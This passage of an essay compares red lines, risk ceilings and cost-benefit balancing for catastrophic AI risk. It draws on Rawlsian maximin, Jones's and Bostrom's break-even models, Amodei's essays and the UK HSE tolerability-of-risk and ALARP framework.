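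OpenAI's November promise also combines an absolute aim with adjustable limits. The company proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people because it thinks even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. It did not promise never to build superintelligence. The limits could "evolve" as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the test would focus on whether the developer can reliably monitor the model. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

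OpenAI can therefore relax every limit it proposed, so long as humanity keeps control. It did not define surrendering control, so the company must judge whether a particular system would cause it. It also wants other developers to adopt the same standards. In September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, and it wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost".

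### Catastrophes that nobody can undo

A small risk becomes a large one if people keep taking it. Suppose that AI development carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe every year. The chance of getting through fifty years without a catastrophe is 0.99 to the power of 50, or 60.5%, which leaves a 39.5% chance of catastrophe. Over 500 years, the chance of catastrophe would be 99.3%.

Each of those years might bring benefits that looked well worth a 1% risk at the time. But later benefits cannot repair the loss if the catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. With most risks, a society that judges badly can pay for the damage, study what went wrong and change its rules. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the Global Call, warns that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". Balancing relies on estimates that people would normally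 correct through experience. If the first serious error leaves no chance to correct them, it is safer to have a limit that holds even when the estimates look favourable.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays at 1%. If safety research halved it every year, the total risk would never reach 2%. Large benefits might then justify a short dangerous period.

Someone who prefers balancing can also accept that the catastrophe is irreversible and count the whole loss. If a catastrophe would end all future benefits, the loss is much larger, and the balancing rule becomes stricter without any red line. Defenders of red lines doubt that anyone can put the right number on that loss. In the three-option example, raising the number by about a quarter was enough to change the result from general release to no release, and no developer could show that another's number for the end of civilisation was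 wrong.

A ceiling on each model's risk also doesn't limit the total risk from repeated releases. A developer that released one model a year, each exactly at the 0.1% limit, would have a 4.9% chance of causing a catastrophe within fifty years. If ten developers each released four such models a year, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 33% within ten years. Under the Seoul text, each company compares its own models with its own thresholds, so every company could keep its promise while the total risk kept growing. To keep the total below 1% over fifty years, the combined risk from all developers would have to stay below about 0.02% a year. The irreversibility argument therefore supports a shared limit on total risk more than separate limits for each model.

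Raman and colleagues find a related problem with assessing marginal risk. If developers compare each new model only with those already available, each increase in risk can look small while the overall risk rises rapidly. Ten successive increases of 10%, for example, would multiply the original risk by about 2.6. They call this a slippery slope, especially for models with published weights, which developers cannot take back.

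### Choosing by the worst outcome

Nobody has a reliable figure for the yearly risk. Some philosophers think this kind of ignorance is itself a reason to rule an option out, and they draw on a thought experiment in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. He argued that they would choose the society whose worst position was better than the worst position in any other. This rule is called maximin because it maximises the minimum.

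Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, point out that Rawls knew maximin was often a poor way to make decisions. He thought it made sense in special circumstances, with three main features:

1. The people choosing have little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
2. The maximin choice guarantees them an acceptable minimum, and they care little about gaining more than that.
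3. The alternatives have outcomes that they could not accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a rule for public policy, which he named the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. When the conditions hold, policymakers should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Gardiner added that the possible outcomes must be realistic. Otherwise, anyone could block a policy by imagining a disaster.

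A defender of red lines can argue that frontier AI meets these conditions. Estimates of catastrophic risk vary widely. If a developer holds back a new model, the worst result is roughly the world as it is, which most people can accept. With either kind of release in the three-option example, the worst result may be a catastrophe, so under maximin the developer should hold back. A larger benefit cannot change the answer, because the rule compares only the worst outcomes.

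This reasoning supports a rule stricter than a risk ceiling. Maximin does not take probability into account, so it would forbid restricted release at a 0.05% risk as firmly as general release at 0.3%. A developer that could not estimate probabilities would also be unable to tell whether its risk was below a 0.1% limit. Not knowing the probabilities is a better reason to ban particular uses or abilities outright, as IDAIS and the Global Call propose, than to ask companies to keep risk below a set level.

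How long such a ban should last depends on the reason for caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes aversion to ambiguity from avoidance of risk. People who are averse to ambiguity cannot assign precise probabilities, so they decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. People who avoid risk pay more attention to bad outcomes even when they can assign probabilities. Better evidence reduces ambiguity, so a limit based on ambiguity ought to loosen as knowledge improves. OpenAI's evolving limits would work this way. Someone who avoids risk might want to keep the limit even after scientists have measured the probabilities well.

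Rawls's claim that people would care little about further gains is the easiest to dispute. The lecture notes for Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2024* (2024) object that everyone cares at least a little about having more than the minimum, since Rawls defines the goods as things that everyone wants. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* identifies this indifference as one of the psychological assumptions Rawls needs for rational people to choose maximin. The claim is harder to defend for AI, because a new model might lead to medical treatments that some people urgently need.

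Bans are easier to defend when they take away little that people value. The Global Call cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. But a country loses little by giving up chemical weapons and may lose a great deal by giving up a general-purpose technology.

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), objected to maximin more broadly. He argued that a person who followed it would turn down a far better job in another city because the flight there might crash. This is a good objection to using maximin everywhere, but Rawls's conditions exclude the case because airlines have reliable accident statistics and the person cares a lot about the better job.

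Real decisions are also more complicated than the thought experiment, which is Steigleder and colleagues' main objection. The philosopher Henry Shue applies Rawls's conditions to climate change and argues that societies must cut emissions quickly, because people today can bear the cost while delay could end civilisation. Steigleder and colleagues reply that no single actor makes this decision, that nobody knows in enough detail what a carbon-free global energy system would look like, and that some of the measures might themselves carry catastrophic risks.

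Comparing the worst outcomes no longer gives a clear answer if holding back could also end in catastrophe, as when a developer that stops might leave the field to a less careful one. Maximin therefore works best for limits that every developer observes, which the Global Call asks governments to arrange. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. Absolute priority for avoiding catastrophe also faces formal objections, because nearly every option carries some risk.

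### People who never agreed to the risk

A balancing rule adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 20,000 units, so that general release has a benefit of 100, an expected loss of 60 and a net value of 40. Suppose also that the model's users and investors make up half the population and receive the entire benefit, while everyone shares the risk equally. Each half then bears an expected loss of 30, which leaves the users and investors with a net gain of 70 and everyone else with only the loss. The rule still permits the release because the total is positive.

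Rawls holds that each person has an inviolability "that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override", and that advantages for many do not make up for sacrifices imposed on a few. He was writing about social institutions and basic liberties, so applying this to technological risk extends his argument. Still, the objection looks at least as strong when a few people receive most of the gains and everyone is exposed to the danger.

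Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, bases a rule for regulators on what people could agree to beforehand. Under this rule, regulators should permit a risky but beneficial activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. In the example, the users and investors could satisfy the rule by giving 40 of their 100 units to the other group. They would still be 30 ahead, and the other group would be 10 ahead. They would have to pay in advance, because after a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to pay or receive compensation.

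Under this rule, a large enough benefit, shared widely enough, could still justify a serious risk, so the rule does not set an absolute limit. Someone who wants one has to add that people may refuse certain risks whatever they are offered in return, or that some of those affected, most obviously future generations, cannot be part of any agreement. Shue argues that a society that gambles with future generations' climate exploits them for illegitimate gains to people living now. One could make the same complaint about a developer that risks human extinction.

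A strict requirement of consent, though, would rule out nearly everything. Drivers, for example, put pedestrians at risk without asking them. Steigleder and colleagues, who are sympathetic to rights-based ethics, admit that it tends to prohibit imposing any risk. A ceiling does not solve this problem, because a developer that stays below 0.1% still exposes everyone to some risk without their consent. If a model is withheld, the people who would have benefited from it did not consent to that either.

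The consent argument is strongest against companies that set the limit alone. Raman and colleagues want a wide range of people to help set thresholds, partly because tolerance for risk differs between countries. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one. They cite a 2024 survey by Risto Uuk and colleagues in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. A public decision would give the people exposed to the risk some say in how much of it to accept, though it would not give each of them a veto.

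### When developers estimate their own benefits

Developers are not impartial, so balancing may be the wrong rule for them even if it would be right for an impartial judge. They gain from releasing their models, and under a balancing rule they also estimate how much good a release will do. At Anthropic, two senior executives usually decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

The three-option example shows how much this can matter. In the case where a catastrophe causes a loss of 50,000 units, general release has a true benefit of 100 and a true catastrophe risk of 0.3%, so it should not go ahead. The table shows what happens when the developer uses more favorable figures.

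| Figures for general release | Benefit | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Net value | Balancing rule | 0.1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 100 | 0.3% | 150 | −50 | Forbids | Forbids |
| Benefit a quarter too high, risk a fifth too low | 125 | 0.24% | 120 | +5 | Permits | Forbids |
| Benefit doubled, risk halved | 200 | 0.15% | 75 | +125 | Permits | Forbids |
| Benefit doubled, risk divided by four | 200 | 0.075% | 37.5 | +162.5 | Permits | Permits |

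The balancing rule fails after modest errors, because optimism about benefits and optimism about risk multiply each other. If the developer doubles the benefit and halves the risk, a release that is really worth −50 units appears to be worth +125. The ceiling still blocks it, because the estimated risk of 0.15% is above the limit. The ceiling ignores benefit, so even a claimed benefit of a million units would not change that result. But it still depends on the risk estimate, and if the developer divides the risk by four, the estimate falls to 0.075% and the ceiling also fails to block the release.

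This protection has a drawback when the estimates are accurate. The developer that uses only the ceiling then chooses restricted release and loses 5 units, while the one that balances holds back and avoids that loss. If both developers estimate every option's benefits at twice their true value and its risks at half, the one that balances chooses general release and causes an expected net loss of 50, while the other still chooses restricted release and loses 5. If estimates are always either accurate or wrong by this amount, the ceiling does better on average when the chance of error is above 10%.

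These numbers are invented, and there has been no global AI catastrophe to check a developer's estimates against. It is reasonable to suspect bias, but its size is unknown. A supporter of balancing can add that bias is a reason to let someone else make the estimates rather than to ignore benefits. An independent body with good estimates could weigh risks against benefits without a developer's conflict of interest. A ceiling also gives the developer a strong reason to distort the risk estimate, since the whole decision depends on whether it is below the limit.

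Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to allow for errors about risk. They would set thresholds very conservatively, and for models with published weights they suggest a threshold about halfway to a human expert's level of dangerous ability. For some thresholds, they would also ignore a model's safeguards when judging its abilities, because users can often get around them or remove them by further training.

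A margin protects only against errors smaller than itself. In the example, a ceiling of 0.07% would still block general release if the developer understated the risk by a factor of four, but not by a factor of five, because the estimate would then be 0.06%. Raman and colleagues therefore also want governments to develop the ability to check developers' claims about their models. A ceiling needs this independent check on risk as much as a balancing rule does, but it doesn't need one on benefits.

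## The case for letting benefits count against catastrophic risk

A ceiling ignores benefits, so it treats a model that could help cure a common cancer the same as one that writes better advertisements. People who want benefits to count object that people will die if the first model is held back. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a world without superintelligence is not safe either, pointing out that about 170,000 people die every day.

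If a new technology would prevent a tenth of those deaths, refusing it would allow about 6 million deaths a year. A 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths. If a developer permanently refused the technology because its risk was just over 0.1%, within a year and a half the refusal would have allowed more deaths than it could be expected to prevent.

The comparison counts only people now alive and gives a death the developer causes the same weight as one it fails to prevent. Someone who thinks causing deaths is worse can give the catastrophe extra weight, but if that weight is finite, a large enough benefit will still outweigh the catastrophe.

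### The break-even risk

Under the balancing rule, the benefit *B* must exceed the expected loss, *p* × *C*. Dividing both sides by *C* gives the break-even risk, the highest chance of catastrophe that the benefit can justify:

*p\** = *B* / *C*

In the three-option example, general release has a benefit of 100 units. If a catastrophe does 20,000 units of harm, the break-even risk is 100 / 20,000, or 0.5%. The actual risk is 0.3%, so general release is worth it. A developer that keeps to the 0.1% ceiling chooses restricted release instead and gives up 30 units of net value. If a catastrophe does 50,000 units of harm, the break-even risk falls to 0.2% and general release is no longer worth it. If the benefit were 1,000 units and the harm 20,000, a risk of up to 5% would be justified.

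This compares each option with doing nothing. To compare general with restricted release, the developer has to divide the extra benefit by the cost of catastrophe. General release adds 80 units of benefit, which justifies up to 0.4 percentage points of extra risk. It adds only 0.25 points of risk, so it is still the better choice.

For large risks, the formula has to allow for a catastrophe also destroying the benefit. Let *V₀* be the value of the future without the technology and *V₁* its value if the technology succeeds, and count extinction as zero. Going ahead is better if (1 − *p*) × *V₁* exceeds *V₀*, so the break-even risk is 1 − *V₀* / *V₁*. If *V₀* is 20,000 and the technology would add 100, the break-even risk is 0.498% instead of 0.5%. The difference becomes important when the technology would transform people's lives, as the two best-known attempts to calculate an acceptable risk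 from AI assume.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

In his first model, society chooses how many years, *T*, to use the AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries a chance *δ* of extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. Society chooses the *T* that maximises the chance of survival times the survivors' welfare.

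Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000. If the AI produces growth of 10%, one more year of using it gains people a tenth of a year's consumption in every later year. It also exposes them to a chance *δ* of losing their lives, with each lost year worth six times a year's consumption. The break-even risk is 0.1 / 6, or about 1.7% for each year of use, so society should use the AI if the risk is 1% but never start if it is 2%. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

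As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so they value their lives more highly relative to it. The break-even risk therefore falls, and eventually it no longer exceeds the actual risk. With a risk of 1% a year, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon this happens depends on *γ* (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

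| *γ* | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so welfare has an upper limit. In Jones's units, an average American's welfare is 6 and the limit is 7, so even infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero.

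The same reasoning implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people. When *γ* is 2, someone with half the average American consumption would break even at a risk of 4% a year, and someone with twice the average at about 0.8%. A single limit for everyone would be too strict for the first person and too lax for the second.

In Jones's second model, the economy grows 2% a year without AI, and extinction is a one-off risk when society adopts AI. AI can also reduce mortality. Without AI, people have a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. In the more hopeful version, AI halves that chance, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

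| *γ* | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10%, mortality halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth, but longer lives raise the acceptable risk to more than a quarter. Extra years of life do not lose value as people grow richer, and Jones notes that they are measured in the same units as the risk of extinction. The case for taking a large risk is therefore much stronger if AI extends lives than if it only makes people wealthier.

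These percentages are far above the 0.1% ceiling in the three-option example, but they do not apply to an ordinary new model, because Jones assumes growth of at least five times the normal rate. A chatbot that made office work slightly faster would justify only a tiny fraction of that risk.

### Bostrom on people alive today

Bostrom asks whether superintelligence would lengthen the lives of people who already exist, leaving wealth aside. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left. In his model, success means medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and failure means everyone dies immediately. The break-even risk, below which developing superintelligence raises average life expectancy, is 1 − 40 / 1,400, or 97.1%.

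If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the break-even risk of catastrophe would be 33.3%. Bostrom therefore compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

Both figures apply only if the choice is between launching immediately and never launching. A launch could be delayed, so Bostrom also calculates how long people should wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. Some of his results are below.

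| Risk at the start | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year | Risk falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 6.8 months | 8.2 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

(The percentages at the top are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%.)

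Waiting is worthwhile only while it saves more lives, by making AI safer, than are lost in the meantime. On Bostrom's assumptions, people should launch at a risk of about 19% if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and at about 3% if it halves the risk each year. Under a 0.1% ceiling, they would have to wait much longer. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, it would take 50 years to reach the ceiling, by which time 72% of the people in the model would have died.

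Other assumptions strengthen the case for waiting. If people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it, and safety research makes no progress, they should never launch at a risk of 50%. Bostrom also tries a version in which people gain less from each extra year the longer they live, which lengthens most of the waits, usually only slightly.

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could then study the real system and might make it safer very quickly. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. He would also let safety tests determine the launch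 date, with a longer wait if the system keeps failing them.

Many readers took *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speed. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. A commenter in the paper's online discussion objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, but that people would still quote it in favour of going faster. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In a note at the top of the online version, he adds that anyone choosing the best date would also have to consider factors he left out, the most important being future generations.

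### When future generations count

Bostrom had included them in an earlier paper and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the stars. With ten billion people around each star in our local supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom argued that this favors safety over haste, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of that future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save as much. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of more than ten million years in return for that reduction. Bostrom concluded that such a person should put reducing existential risk above everything else.

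The two papers reach opposite conclusions about the same choice. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone if people launch it now, and ten years of safety research would reduce this to 7%. With Bostrom's 2026 figures, people alive today would live an average of 1,120 more years if they launch now and 1,023 if they wait, because many would die during the delay. If only their interests count, they should launch now or within a few months. If all future generations count equally, the 13-percentage-point gain in humanity's chance of survival would justify a delay of 130 million years, so they should wait the ten years.

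Bostrom's 2003 argument still balances benefits against risks. It gives safety almost absolute priority only because the value of the future is so large. This also makes it depend on multiplying small changes in probability by enormous stakes, which raises its own problems. Bostrom also noted in 2003 that people who care only about those now living would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age. He develops that view in his later paper.

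In Jones's model, giving future generations more weight can raise the acceptable risk of extinction as well as lower it, depending on what AI does. If AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, and *γ* is 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too. In a simpler example from Jones, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles the length of every life for ever. A society that gave all generations equal weight would then accept a 50% risk of extinction.

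The two results differ because of how long the benefit lasts. If AI would double the length of every future life, and people could never achieve this without AI, the benefit grows with the length of the future, as does the loss from extinction. If people would achieve this without AI a century later, AI helps only the generations in between, which is a small gain in a long future. Jones's high figures assume that mortality never improves without AI.

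Refusing AI might also leave humanity exposed to other threats, such as engineered pandemics, that AI could help prevent. If these threats carried a total extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction over 200 years would be 18%. A 10% risk from an AI that removed them all would then be worth taking even for the sake of future generations. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed accumulating background risks against the one-off risk of superintelligence, and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

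### Amodei on risks that developers can change

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives more personal reasons for counting benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also warns of loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, but that building it too fast is "reckless".

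Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he rejected the idea that developers are throwing "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, including how carefully they train models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

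If he is right, a developer should do more than compare today's risk with today's benefit. Suppose the developer in the three-option example could spend another year on safety before general release. This would reduce the risk from 0.3% to 0.05%, and the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 to 95. The net value would be 85 if a catastrophe counts as a loss of 20,000, and 70 if it counts as a loss of 50,000. In both cases, waiting is much better than any of the original options. It also satisfies the 0.1% ceiling, so the developer would choose it under either rule.

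In the September essay, Amodei argues for slowing down because an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to make AI systems follow human intentions more reliably. But he still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. That promise makes his position partly an absolute limit, since no benefit would then justify continuing.

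The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this optimism without explaining why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would find out that it could not. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant party, since fear of rivals cannot be his decisive reason if he would not.

Developers' ability to control the risk supports balancing only if they use that ability. Under Anthropic's risk-benefit determination, the company judges both its own precautions and its models' benefits. Defenders of absolute limits worry that developers are biased in favour of release, and that worry applies to both judgments.

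### Benefits that arrive late

A ceiling would only delay many of the benefits it seems to sacrifice. If a developer holds a model back for a year and then releases a safer version, society loses only a year of benefits. The break-even formula should then count only the benefits lost by waiting, which are 5 units in the example with an extra year of safety work. Dividing 5 by 20,000 gives a break-even of 0.025 percentage points of added risk, but releasing immediately adds 0.25 points, ten times as much.

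Jones accepts that it may be best to delay AI until people can no longer make it safer, and says his calculations apply from that point on. He also cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delay can be best when some of a transformative technology's harm is irreversible. Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to cover pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024). After finding an error in his code in August 2025, he reported that a pause is best in some cases.

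People who die during the delay lose the benefits completely. This is Bostrom's strongest reply, but his model overstates how many people would die. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. The actual rate is about 0.8%, or 62 million deaths among eight billion people, because most deaths come late in life. At that rate, about a third as many people would die during a short wait. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in his model is eight months. At the actual death rate, it would be several years.

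He has a better argument about pauses that go wrong. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. A brief pause might become permanent, so that its benefits would be lost rather than delayed. Computing power might also build up during the pause and make later progress more sudden. These are reasons to design a pause carefully and to include the chance of failure when estimating the harm it would do.

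### Who gains and who bears the risk

Both models assume that everyone who bears the risk also shares the benefit. If only half the population received Bostrom's life-extending treatment, the break-even risk would fall only from 97.1% to 94.4%, even though the other half would gain nothing.

People do not all gain equally, even if everyone receives the treatment. If it adds 20 years, someone with 10 years left breaks even at a risk of 67%, and someone with 60 years left at 25%. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than healthy and comfortable people. Many ethical views give extra weight to the worst off, and he argues that such views favour a faster launch.

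Healthy people in rich countries lose the least by waiting, so this is a serious reply to anyone who thinks that fairness always favours caution. The argument holds only if the treatment reaches the people whose needs are used to justify the risk. Bostrom leaves aside the possibility that the leading country, or those who build the technology, will gain much more than others. A balancing rule could require developers to show that a benefit will reach poor people before counting it as a benefit to them.

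### What extinction costs

The hardest number to agree on is the size of the loss from extinction. Suppose a technology would give each of eight billion people one extra year of healthy life and do nothing for later generations. The table shows how much extinction risk this benefit would justify if people alive today have an average of 40 years left.

| What extinction would destroy | Years of life lost | Break-even risk |
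|---|---|---|
| The remaining lives of people alive today | 320 billion | 2.5% |
| 1,000 years of humanity at its present size | 8 trillion | 0.1% |
| A million years of humanity at its present size | 8 quadrillion | 0.0001% |

The benefit is the same in each row, but the rows use different assumptions about whether it is bad that people who might have lived are never born. Philosophers have not settled that question. Jones points out that his model, even in the first row, treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and if they are right, the acceptable risk is lower.

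A developer that weighs benefits against catastrophic risk has to take a position on how much harm a catastrophe would do, a question it has no special authority to answer. But adopting a ceiling on risk doesn't avoid the question. If the developer refuses a benefit of 100 units because the risk is just over a ceiling of 0.1%, it acts as though a catastrophe would do at least 100,000 units of harm. Refusing a benefit of 1,000 units at the same risk raises that figure to at least a million. Supporters of balancing would rather have the developer state its figure openly, so that other people can dispute it.

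## The case for a risk ceiling with balancing below it

British safety regulators have combined a risk ceiling with balancing since the 1980s. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station at Sizewell, asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, to publish guidelines on how much risk such stations could impose. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to all the hazards HSE regulates.

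### Three regions of risk

HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and still want it reduced. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is. The framework has three regions:

- In the unacceptable region, the activity must stop unless the operator can bring the risk down.
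- In the tolerable region, the activity may continue, but the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a requirement known as ALARP.
- In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is so small that HSE does not usually ask for more precautions.

HSE drew the boundaries by looking at risks that people already live with.

| Boundary | Yearly risk of death for one person | HSE's comparison |
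|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepts |
| Upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | The average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| Start of the broadly acceptable region | 1 in 1,000,000 | The risk of being electrocuted at home |

The limit is stricter for the public because other people impose the risk on them. For new nuclear power stations, HSE adopted a tougher benchmark of 1 in 100,000, partly because new stations could meet it.

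Accidents that kill many people at once have a separate limit. HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. That figure comes from a study of the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the limits on individual risk "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. HSE has banned a few things outright, such as the potent carcinogen 2-naphthylamine, but industry had alternatives to that chemical. The British record therefore shows that regulators can run such a system for decades, but it is much weaker evidence that a ceiling would hold for a technology that people badly wanted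 and could not make safe.

The framework is still in use. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and moving the framework to new web pages, but said it did not intend to change the principles.

### How HSE weighs costs and benefits

In the tolerable region, an operator must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, and more for kinds of death that people particularly dread. Suppose 1,000 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying each year, and new equipment would halve that risk, preventing 0.05 deaths a year, worth about £50,000. The employer would have to buy the equipment if it cost £50,000 a year, and probably even if it cost much more. The closer a risk is to the upper limit, the more HSE expects the operator to spend for each unit of risk removed.

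ALARP is therefore stricter than the balancing test in the three-option example. Suppose the developer in that example chooses restricted release and could add a filter that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 0.05% to 0.03% but also blocks useful requests worth 6 units. If a catastrophe would do 20,000 units of harm, the filter reduces expected harm by 4 units. A developer maximizing net value would leave the filter out. Under ALARP it would probably have to include the filter, since losing 6 units of benefit is not grossly disproportionate to preventing 4 units of expected harm.

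ALARP compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes. HSE also takes into account the benefits of the activity itself. It notes that people tolerate risks for the sake of jobs, electricity and convenience, and it considers a ban when the benefits cannot justify the risk.

Above the upper limit, HSE treats a risk as "unacceptable whatever the level of benefits associated with the activity". The operator must reduce the risk or stop, unless there are "exceptional reasons for the activity or practice to be retained". HSE does not define those reasons. Its clearest example is the emergency services, who may briefly take an intolerable risk to save lives. It also says that people may tolerate different risks in peace and in war. In the nuclear document, HSE thought that people would accept a disaster that was certain to happen only to avoid an even greater misfortune.

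The upper limit is therefore not quite an absolute red line, because it allows exceptions for rescue work and for avoiding a greater misfortune. Both exceptions are for preventing harm, so a similar exception for AI would be narrow. A developer could not claim it for a better office assistant, but might be able to for a model that could stop a pandemic.

HSE wanted a ceiling because weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on risk, and it believed that society rejects some risks because harm is too likely or the consequences are too extreme. It also wanted balancing below the ceiling because a system made only of fixed limits tends to rest on unrealistic worst cases and can impose costs out of proportion to the safety gained.

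The British system also divides responsibility. Operators must reduce the risk, and HSE judges whether they have done enough. Some high-risk activities may go ahead only with HSE's consent. HSE left it to Parliament and the public to decide whether the benefits of nuclear power justify its risks. At Anthropic, the executives who decide whether to release a model usually do all of this themselves.

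### What Koessler and colleagues propose for AI

Koessler and colleagues describe HSE's two limits as one way to set risk thresholds for frontier AI, but note that critics find ALARP vague and blame it for holding back innovation. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have capability thresholds.

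For example, suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack. If 20 groups attempt an attack each year, the model can raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 200,000. Testers would then look for the level of biological ability that gives this much help, and the developer would need stronger safeguards at or above that level. Koessler and colleagues think companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and neglected how likely that is, which can make capability thresholds too strict.

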